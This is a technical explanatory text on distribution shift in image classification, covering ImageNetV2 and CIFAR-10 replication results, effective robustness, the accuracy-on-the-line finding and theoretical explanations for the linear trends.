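Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, but the rankings hardly changed. The best model on the old CIFAR-10 test set was also the best on the new one, and the best model on the old ImageNet test set came third on the new one. The lines also predict individual scores well. For a CIFAR-10 model with an old score of 95.0%, the line gives 1.69 × 95.0 − 72.7 = 87.9%, and a wide residual network with that old score got 88.5%. For an ImageNet model with an old score of 78.3%, the line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and ResNet-152, which had that old score, got 67.0%.

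A slope above 1 means that models gained more than a point on the new test set for each point gained on the old one. On CIFAR-10, an increase in the old score from 90% to 95% raises the predicted new score from 79.4% to 87.9%. If models had overfit to the old test set, later models should have gained less on new images than on old ones.

The exact slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because drops in percentage points tend to shrink as accuracy nears 100%. On the probit scale, the slope is only about 1.04 for a line through the best and worst CIFAR-10 models, and about 0.94 for a line through the best ImageNet model and AlexNet, a network from 2012. Still, accuracy on the new images clearly kept improving. Recht and colleagues also say they can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount.

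The researchers tested several other explanations for the CIFAR-10 drop. About 8% of the old test pictures had near-duplicates in the training set, but this inflated the score of a model with 93% accuracy by only 0.6 points. Retuning one model raised its new score from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new pictures to the training data barely helped either. Networks trained to tell old test pictures from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so whatever had changed was hard to detect, at least with so few pictures.

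The choice of images clearly mattered on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues made two further test sets from the same candidate images, using those that more workers had selected.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

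The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the most likely cause of the drop in accuracy and that the new images were slightly harder. The extra difficulty was odd, because the two sets had matching selection frequencies.

### How noise made the new images harder

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue that the frequencies only appeared to match. With about ten workers per image, a selection frequency is a noisy estimate of the share of all workers who would select the image. The noise is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, but it still biases the matching because ImageNet's makers had already filtered the original images for clarity, while the Flickr candidates included many poor ones.

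An invented example shows the effect. Suppose 90% of all workers would select a clear image and 50% would select a doubtful one. In the original test set 90% of the images are clear, but among the Flickr candidates only 30% are. Now take the images that exactly eight of ten workers selected. A clear image gets this result with a probability of 19.4%, and a doubtful one with a probability of 4.4%. By Bayes' rule, the share of clear images among the original ones with this result is

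(0.9 × 0.194) / (0.9 × 0.194 + 0.1 × 0.044) = 98%

The same calculation for the candidates, with 0.3 and 0.7 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, gives 65%. Matching the two groups on "eight out of ten" therefore replaces images that are almost all clear with images of which a third are doubtful.

More workers would reduce the bias but not remove it. Engstrom and colleagues show this in a simple model where the true frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the original set and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which has a lower average, among the candidates. With n workers per image, the matched set is a mixture:

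n/(n + α + β) × original + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × candidates

If α and β are both 2 and there are ten workers, 29% of the new set follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates.

To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again, with old and new images in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas the new images had been two points ahead in the first measurement. They also repeated the matching on the first study's data with five workers per image instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise was the cause.

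They then estimated how accurate models would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original test set. Treating the 40-worker frequencies as exact cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because frequencies from 40 workers are still noisy, they also fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, which reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this estimate, the bias explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so after the correction there is no longer evidence that models gain more on the new images than on the old.

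Several things could account for the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers select images more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction doesn't include. Both the workers who first built ImageNet and the recent workers had to select the original images, while only the recent workers had to select the new ones. There may also be some genuine distribution shift or overfitting.

Both studies hold that the new images are harder, and Engstrom and colleagues explain how harder images got into the test set. Models do make more mistakes on ImageNetV2, but a more faithful copy of ImageNet would probably have produced a much smaller drop in accuracy. The drop of 11 to 14 points is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of changing only the sample.

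### People on the same images

Recht and colleagues tested whether the new CIFAR-10 images were harder for people than the old ones. They had nine graduate students label the roughly 5% of images in each test set that the most models got wrong. On average, the students were 0.8 percentage points more accurate on the new images.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of them trained themselves to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then labelled 1,000 images from the original validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. Many images show several objects, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug, so an answer counted as right if it matched any correct label.

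| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Each of the five people had nearly the same accuracy on both test sets, within one point, while the models dropped by 5 to 8 points on the new one. The least accurate person, who did worse than the best model on the old images, did better than it on the new ones. On the 590 classes that are objects rather than organisms, the best person scored 99.8% on ImageNetV2 and the best model scored 89.1%.

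With 1,000 images per set, each score is uncertain by a point or more, but all five people are unlikely to have shown so little change by chance. Three of them had reviewed labels for these images before, but they took a six-month break to forget them, and the two who had never seen the images did about as well. All five were also unusually careful labellers, who had a written guide and spent a median of 26 seconds per image. The Mechanical Turk workers scanned grids of 48 images and selected the new ones less often. The new images may be harder to recognise at a glance but no harder for a trained person who takes time, which would explain both results. Either way, good accuracy on ImageNet doesn't have to come with a drop on ImageNetV2.

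### Missing and wrong labels

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the drop comes from the labels. They found that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images had more than one valid label, against 16% of the original images. Across 315 models, accepting any valid label reduced the drops from between 6 and 14 points to between 0 and 11, and 78 models lost less than one point. They conclude that the drop is largely an artefact of scoring against a single label.

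That claim is probably too strong. The labels for the two test sets came from separate relabelling projects, and accepting more labels per image makes a test set easier. Shankar and colleagues had the same people review both sets and, according to Anzaku and colleagues, found several valid labels on 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones, a much smaller difference. With those labels, the models' accuracy still dropped by 5 to 8 points.

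Other labels are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 original validation images and found about 12% of the labels incorrect. Also, 3.8% of the images contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. To estimate the errors in ImageNetV2, they used images on which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. On the original set, that shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time according to the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, it differed from the existing label 11.15% of the time. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, the difference implies at least 436 wrong labels in ImageNetV2, though some of these may be correct but incomplete, since each image has only one label.

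Wrong labels don't seem to be much more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original test set. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) estimates that 11.9% of ImageNetV2 images are mislabelled, compared with 11.1% or 15.7% of the original images, depending on who relabelled them. The higher figure comes from a procedure more like the one used for ImageNetV2. The errors are concentrated in the images that are hardest for models. Of the 726 ImageNetV2 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 67% had a wrong label, so anyone who studies these shared failures to learn what models can't recognise will mostly be looking at bad labels. The drop in accuracy persists in newer models. Another group of 36, most of them trained on far more data than ImageNet, averaged 79% on the original images and 72% on ImageNetV2.

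Models may also have overfitted to the way ImageNet's makers chose labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer et al., 2020) collected new labels for the original validation images using a different procedure, with five people judging each proposed label. Recent models had improved substantially less on these labels than on the original ones. ImageNetV2 is poorly suited to detecting this kind of overfitting because Recht and colleagues copied the original labelling procedure. A model that had learned that procedure's quirks could keep much of its advantage on the new images.

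## Robustness measured apart from accuracy on 204 ImageNet models

A model can score better on shifted data because it is better at recognising images in general. Model B, for example, was slightly more accurate than model A under the shift, but it had been ten points ahead before the shift. According to Taori and colleagues, researchers usually cited higher accuracy on an OOD test set as evidence that a training method made models robust. On ImageNetV2, almost anything that raises ID accuracy would meet this standard, because the two accuracies rise together. Taori and colleagues instead proposed measuring how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what its ID accuracy predicts.

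### Effective and relative robustness

Write acc₁(f) and acc₂(f) for the ID and OOD accuracy of a model f, and β(x) for the OOD accuracy of a typical model whose ID accuracy is x. The effective robustness of f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

To estimate β, Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, which had seen only the usual ImageNet training photographs and had no special method for robustness. They converted both accuracies to logits, or log-odds, because this gave the best linear fits, and fitted a straight line:

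logit(β(x)) = a + b · logit(x)

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

Relative robustness compares a model f′, trained with some method for robustness, with the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If b is 1 and a is −log 2, for example, the shift halves a typical model's odds of being right. An ID accuracy of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Half of that is 1.5 to 1, so β(75%) is 60%. Suppose we apply two hypothetical methods, P and Q, to a model on this line.

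| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 | |
| Method P | 66.7% | 55% | 50% | +5 | −5 |
| Method Q | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | +6.7 |

Method P makes the model less sensitive to the shift but lowers ID accuracy so much that the model also does worse on the shifted data. Method Q gives the best OOD accuracy, but any other method that reached 80% ID accuracy would probably do as well. Taori and colleagues want a robustness method to have both positive ρ and positive τ.

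Effective robustness is also less sensitive to flaws in the test set. If ImageNetV2 accidentally contains harder images, the standard models score lower too, which lowers β and leaves ρ mostly unchanged.

### The models and the tests

The 204 models ranged from AlexNet to the best networks of 2020. They included the 78 standard models, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or distorted training images, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet set. Taori and colleagues tested them in up to 213 conditions. Most conditions were synthetic: 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, as well as adversarial attacks and pictures redrawn in other styles.

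There were seven natural shifts, of three kinds:

- Four dataset shifts used separately collected images. ImageNetV2 was one, and ObjectNet, with objects in varied scenes, was another. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust supplied single frames from videos.
- Two consistency shifts used the same videos. ID accuracy was accuracy on one frame, and for OOD accuracy a model had to be right on that frame and on up to 20 similar-looking neighbours. One mistake counted as a failure.
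- One adversarially filtered shift used ImageNet-A, a set of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

Where a test set covered only some of ImageNet's classes, Taori and colleagues computed ID accuracy on the same classes.

### Most models stayed on the line

On the dataset shifts, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy well. Among the standard models, r² was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, 0.95 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues suggest that the fit on YTBB-Robust is looser because its categories don't match ImageNet's well, or because the video test sets are small. The mismatch seems more likely, since ImageNet-Vid-Robust has a tighter fit with fewer than half as many images as YTBB-Robust.

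Better architectures mostly moved models up the line, and most robustness methods didn't move them above it. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on more data, but extra data often didn't help.

| Model | Extra training data | ρ on ImageNetV2, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photographs from 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
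| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images collected by Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 | The full ImageNet collection | −1.35 |

Even the gains are small. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, about an eighth less than the 8.6 points the line predicts. Standard models also scatter around the line by up to about a point. A wide ResNet had a ρ of −0.87, and BN-Inception, an older network, had +1.0. A ρ of 1 in a single model is therefore weak evidence that its training data made it robust. The evidence is stronger for the Instagram models, because several of different sizes all had values between about 1.3 and 1.6.

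To isolate the effect of the amount of data, Taori and colleagues trained some models on between half and one thirty-second of the ImageNet images, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness didn't. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise treats training-set size alone as irrelevant to effective robustness, and describes CLIP, a later model trained on images with captions, as having high effective robustness. The kind of data may therefore matter more than the amount. But the subsets were all smaller than ImageNet, so the results can't rule out an effect that appears only with much larger datasets.

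Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions that Taori and colleagues analysed separately. Some models trained on more data had a ρ of up to 29.1 points there. But the Instagram and Google training sets may have contained such pictures.

### More robust and less accurate

Adversarial training is a real example of method P. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust consistency test, which uses neighbouring video frames. These frames differ only slightly, much like an image before and after an adversarial attack.

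Taori and colleagues measured relative robustness by comparing variants of ResNet-50 with the ordinary ResNet-50. The adversarially trained variants had an average ρ of +4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5, so on average they classified video frames less accurately than the ordinary model. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lay on the line, the variants' lower ID accuracy reduced their expected OOD accuracy by 12.8 points, and their extra robustness recovered only 4.3 of these. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 62.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one.

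On YTBB-Robust, the average τ was only −0.7, and some adversarially trained models had a positive τ. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained model with additional denoising layers also had a positive τ, of 5.7, and a ρ of 22.7.

### From synthetic to natural shifts

Blurring a photograph is much easier than collecting a new test set, so it would be useful if robustness to synthetic shifts carried over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues computed each model's effective robustness on both kinds of shift and measured the correlation between the two, excluding the standard models.

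| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

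Their conclusion that little or nothing carries over is right for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but the correlations for video are moderate to strong.

Training on a corruption doesn't necessarily help, even when the correlation is good. Of all the synthetic tests, altered brightness had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, at 0.56, yet a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had a ρ of −0.28 on ImageNetV2. Another model, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost 1 point when the saturation changed, while an ordinary model lost 12. On neighbouring video frames, they lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

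Failing to control for ID accuracy can make the transfer of robustness look much stronger. An earlier study found correlations of nearly 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour changes, but Taori and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.5. More accurate models do better on both tests, so the two scores can rise together even if neither kind of robustness affects the other. The studies also prepared their videos differently, so ID accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

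The same problem affects newer evidence. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. Average scores under 15 synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with scores on real images of bad weather and night. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for brightness changes as a stand-in for night. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average. That may be good enough for choosing among existing models. But they didn't adjust for ID accuracy, so a developer can't infer from the correlation whether training on artificial snow would help in real snow.

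Synthetic tests can also help to find difficult images. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 classifiers on photographs of images that had been displayed on screens or printed. For each classifier, Wei and colleagues took the images it classified correctly in their original form and ranked them by its average confidence in the correct class under 18 synthetic corruptions. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest average confidence included 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. Ranking by confidence on the original images found 58% and 36%. Under the most extreme print conditions, the synthetic ranking was hardly better than chance.

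### The bend in the ImageNet-A plot

Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the accuracy expected from guessing among 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A, so the results don't fall on a single line.

The way the dataset was filtered can produce this bend. Suppose that images differ only in difficulty, and that each model gets every image right up to some level of difficulty. A ResNet-50 gets 90% of the candidate images right, and the filter keeps only the other 10%. A weaker model gets all of these wrong too, so it scores zero whether it got 60% or 85% of the candidates right. A model that gets 91% of the candidates right gets one tenth of the remaining images right, so one extra point on the candidates becomes 10 points on the filtered set. Real models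 don't all find the same images hard, but there is enough overlap for a bend to appear at the accuracy of the ResNet-50.

A low score on an adversarially filtered set may therefore not last long. Taori and colleagues mention Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning about text. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

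### How much depends on the baseline

Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines on either side of the bend to compute ρ on ImageNet-A. Effective robustness is only meaningful if standard models follow a trend. If ID accuracy didn't predict OOD accuracy, the best prediction for every model would be the average OOD accuracy, and ρ would be the model's OOD accuracy minus that constant.

The scale of the axes matters most at the ends of the line. In the example with halved odds, β is 50% at an ID accuracy of 66.7% and 66.7% at 80%. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the logit line predicts an OOD accuracy of 90.5%, while a straight line through those two points on ordinary axes predicts 85.4%. If the model scores 88%, its ρ is −2.5 on the logit scale and +2.6 on the ordinary scale. In the testbed, EfficientNet-L2 had an ID accuracy of 88.3%, more than three points above any standard model,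 so its ρ of 1.1 depends on extending the line beyond the range of the standard models.

The choice of ID test set can also affect the results. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on different datasets and found contradictory results depending on which dataset the ID test set came from.

Some researchers use "effective robustness" for a different measure. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. The study trained small image models to copy which parts of an image another model uses. Across 15 runs, this ratio correlated at +0.978 with training length. When Ponnock recomputed robustness as distance from a fitted line, the correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 for three choices of baseline models.

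The two results are compatible. Longer training raised OOD accuracy, but by less than the line predicted from the gain in ID accuracy. The ratio of OOD to ID accuracy can also rise without any change in effective robustness. For example, along the line where the OOD odds are half the ID odds, it rises from 0.75 at an ID accuracy of 66.7% to 0.83 at 80%. Ponnock warns that 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% are too few to determine the line well.

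With so few models, it is safer to compare each model with its own untreated version. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) does this for five trained architectures that make forecasts from sensor data. It reports both the error under the worst simulated fault and the ratio of that error to the error on clean data. One can improve while the other worsens, as with ρ and τ. On data from an electricity transformer, RevIN, a method that rescales each stretch of input, increased one network's ratio by 0.209 but reduced its error under the worst fault by 0.040. The network's forecasts under the worst fault were therefore more accurate with RevIN, even though the fault increased its error by a larger factor.

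## The accuracy-on-the-line study

Taori and colleagues studied only ImageNet models, so the lines they found might have been peculiar to ImageNet. Miller and colleagues tested whether ID accuracy also predicts OOD accuracy on other tasks. They ran over 100,000 evaluations on more than 3,000 trained models and on copies saved partway through training. The models ranged from old methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an input the label of the most similar training examples, to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. On many of the distribution shifts, old and new models lay close to the same straight line on probit axes.

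### Satellite images and camera traps

Two of the tasks come from WILDS, the benchmark that also contains the tumour data. Koh and colleagues built it because most research on distribution shift used synthetic changes or artificial pairings, such as training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Other tasks in it involve molecules, online comments, product reviews and computer code. Koh and colleagues included only shifts that substantially lowered performance and left out several that didn't, so we can't use WILDS to estimate how often real shifts lower performance.

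In the satellite task, FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model sorts images into 62 kinds of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The training images date from before 2013 and the OOD test images from 2016 or later. A model's OOD score is its lowest accuracy across five world regions. One model scored 55.3% in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa, which supplied far fewer of the images.

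In the wildlife task, iWildCam, a model identifies 182 animal species in photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. According to *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), the training set has about 130,000 photographs from 243 traps, and the OOD test photographs come from 48 other traps. Each trap has its own angle, lighting, vegetation and mix of animals. WILDS scores this task by macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of its photographs that the model identifies correctly with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

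### How straight the lines were

| Training data | Change in the OOD test set | Models | R² on probit axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic change in brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
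| YCB-Objects, rendered images of objects | Different lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, without pretraining | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

With an R² of 0.997, the line's typical error is about a twentieth of the standard deviation of the OOD scores. For the iWildCam models without pretraining, R² is 0.536 and the typical error is about two thirds of the standard deviation, so these models follow the line only loosely. The pretrained iWildCam models followed a different line, but pretraining did not change the line on FMoW.

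Miller and colleagues conjecture that, on shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 or FMoW, the OOD accuracy of every model trained by ERM is within one percentage point of

Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b)

for some fixed slope a and intercept b. If they are right and a is positive, someone who chooses the model with the best ID accuracy gives up at most two points of OOD accuracy compared with the best possible choice. They don't expect this of every shift. The tumour data, which they call Camelyon17, showed no precise line at all.

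### Changes that moved models along the line

Miller and colleagues also varied one thing at a time on the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2. They changed the size of the models, the strength of regularisation (penalties that discourage overly complex models) and the optimisation algorithm. They also scored networks after every pass through the training data and trained models on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of it. These changes affected accuracy a great deal, but the models stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment. They found the same on CINIC-10, fog, YCB-Objects and FMoW.

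A network stopped early at 85% ID accuracy therefore has about the same OOD accuracy as a weaker model that reaches 85% when fully trained. Training on more data from the same source also raises OOD accuracy, but only as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicts.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about size using images with gradually increasing disturbances. Larger models lost less accuracy because they had higher ID accuracy to begin with. After removing the effect of ID accuracy, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy in one family of vision transformers was −0.358, meaning the larger models did slightly worse than their ID accuracy predicted.

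### What classical theory predicts

Theorists had been working on the relation between ID and OOD performance for years. Their guarantees typically limit the gap between the two accuracies by a distance between the distributions:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to the same event. If it is 0.3, a model with 80% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 50% to 100%, and a model with 90% could have any from 60% to 100%. The bound therefore allows the model with higher ID accuracy to be 40 points worse OOD. It predicts OOD accuracy precisely only when the distance is close to zero, which forces the two accuracies to be nearly equal. On CIFAR-10.2, however, OOD accuracy was clearly lower than ID accuracy but could still be predicted from it almost perfectly.

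These results are consistent because the bound has to hold for every possible model, including ones that nobody would train, while the models people do train behave much more alike.

Other bounds use distances that researchers can estimate from unlabelled data, but they need an extra term, λ, which depends on how well a single model could predict the labels in both distributions. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that λ generally can't be estimated without labels from the test distribution. Even a loose guarantee therefore depends on labels that are usually missing.

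### A line from two Gaussian clouds

To show how a line could arise, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case with two equally common labels, y = 1 and y = −1. Each input x has d features, and inputs with label y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, θᵀx, and predicts its sign.

The classifier is right if y · θᵀx is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Hence

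acc_D(θ) = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖))

and the probit of the accuracy is simply the fraction inside the brackets.

The shift moves the centres and changes the spread:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α, β and γ are positive constants and Δ is a random direction of length 1. An α below 1 brings the clouds closer together, and a γ above 1 makes them wider. Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy gives

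Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ)

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every linear classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. If the two are independent and there are many features, they are almost certainly close to perpendicular, and the cosine is close to zero. Theorem 1 makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

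|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ))| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

For example, let α be 0.7 and γ be 1. An ID accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%. For an ID accuracy of 95%, the same calculation gives about 87.5%.

The error term shrinks as the number of features grows. If β is 0.5, σ is 1 and δ is 0.05, the error term is 0.14 with 100 features, so a model with 90% ID accuracy could have an OOD accuracy from about 78% to 85%. With 100,000 features, the error term is 0.004, which corresponds to about a tenth of a percentage point of OOD accuracy.

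Miller and colleagues simulated this case with 100,000 features, and the linear classifiers behaved as predicted. Nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method did too, although the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem shows that a precise line is possible even when accuracy falls a lot, but it doesn't prove that accuracies on photographs must follow a line, because photographs aren't distributed in round clouds.

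### What breaks the line

Small changes to this model are enough to break the linear trend. If an adversary knows the classifier and picks Δ to point directly against its weights, the cosine is −1. With the same numbers, the classifier with 90% ID accuracy then falls to 65% OOD accuracy instead of 81.5%. A classifier with the same ID accuracy but weights perpendicular to this Δ would still score 81.5%. Similarly, real models with comparable ID accuracy can differ greatly in how well they withstand adversarial attacks.

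Pretraining can instead place a model above the line. This may happen when the pretraining data contain information about the distribution shift, because the model's weights are then no longer independent of Δ.

Third, the shift can change the shape of the clouds. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1.28 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.128 and a variance of 0.01. A classifier that uses only one of these features is right 90% of the time, whichever feature it uses. Now add noise with variance 1 to both features. The first classifier falls to 82% and the second to 55%, because the noise has the same variance as the first feature but 100 times the variance of the second. If the noise in the second feature had a variance of 0.01 instead, both classifiers would fall to 82%.

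Miller and colleagues therefore added two kinds of noise, separately, to the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The first was ordinary Gaussian noise, which is isotropic, meaning it has the same strength in every direction. The second had similar overall strength but the same covariance as the pictures, which vary much more in some directions than in others, for instance because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. For the same collection of models, R² was 0.44 with the isotropic noise and 0.93 with the matched noise.

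The experiment is good evidence that covariance matters, since the Gaussian model predicted the result. But nobody has derived from the model why fog gives a precise line. Miller and colleagues also leave open why every kind of corruption gave a straighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

One can also move a model off the line deliberately, though not usefully. If the classifier with 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy guesses at random on half of the inputs, its accuracy falls to 72.5% ID and 68.8% OOD. The line predicts only 66.2% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so guessing has raised the model's effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, by 2.6 points. The conjecture therefore can't hold for every model one could build from the training data, and Miller and colleagues have no satisfactory way to define the "useful" ones.

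### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) offer an explanation that doesn't assume Gaussian data or linear classifiers. They start from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images right.

Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. All three are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, only the best on another 10%, and none on the remaining 20%. After the shift changes these shares, the middle model's OOD accuracy exceeds the weakest model's by the new share of the second group, and the best model's exceeds the middle one's by the new share of the third. If both groups shrink from 10% to 8%, the three models stay exactly on a line. But if the shares of the first three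 groups become 50%, 40% and 0%, the OOD accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two.

So the shift must also be limited, because a common order of difficulty isn't enough. Mania and Sra require that, for any three models, no group of images that some get right and others get wrong becomes much more or much less common. They checked this for 66 ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, where the share of every such group was between 69% and 138% of its original share, with an allowance of less than one percentage point.

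A limited shift alone also doesn't guarantee that models fall near a line. If three models with the same three ID accuracies as before made their mistakes independently, an equally mild shift could give them OOD accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model would then be 16 points below the line, whereas it could be at most 5.5 points away if the models were perfectly ordered.

Real models come fairly close to being perfectly ordered. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made errors independently, the weaker would be right and the stronger wrong on 14% of images. For the ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of them. Mania and Sra calculate that if this share is at most 5%, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% must all lie within 4.2 percentage points of a single line.

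The real fit is much better than that. The largest deviation was 4.4 points on ordinary axes but about 1 point on probit axes. The explanation therefore accounts for a rough line better than for the precise one. Two straight segments on ordinary axes fitted almost as well as the probit line (R² of 0.997 against 0.998), so the probit scale may have no special significance.

The conditions are also harder to meet on CIFAR-10. Some rare groups of images are up to 2.7 times as common in CIFAR-10.1 as in CIFAR-10, which makes the guarantee weak, although the models still lie on a line. The explanation also leaves open why the models are so similar. The cause could be the training data, the architectures or something else. If Mania and Sra are right, one way to get a model off the line is to build one that makes different mistakes from the others.

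### Looking for a line without labels

To draw the line, researchers need labels for the OOD test set, and someone with enough labels could simply measure each model's accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate it from unlabelled data. The agreement of two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. Baek and colleagues computed the ID and OOD agreement of many pairs of neural networks and plotted them on probit axes, just as Miller and colleagues had plotted accuracy. They found three regularities:

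- When the accuracies lie close to a line, with an R² of at least 0.95, so do the agreements.
- The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
- When the accuracies have an R² of 0.75 or less, the agreements don't lie close to a line either.

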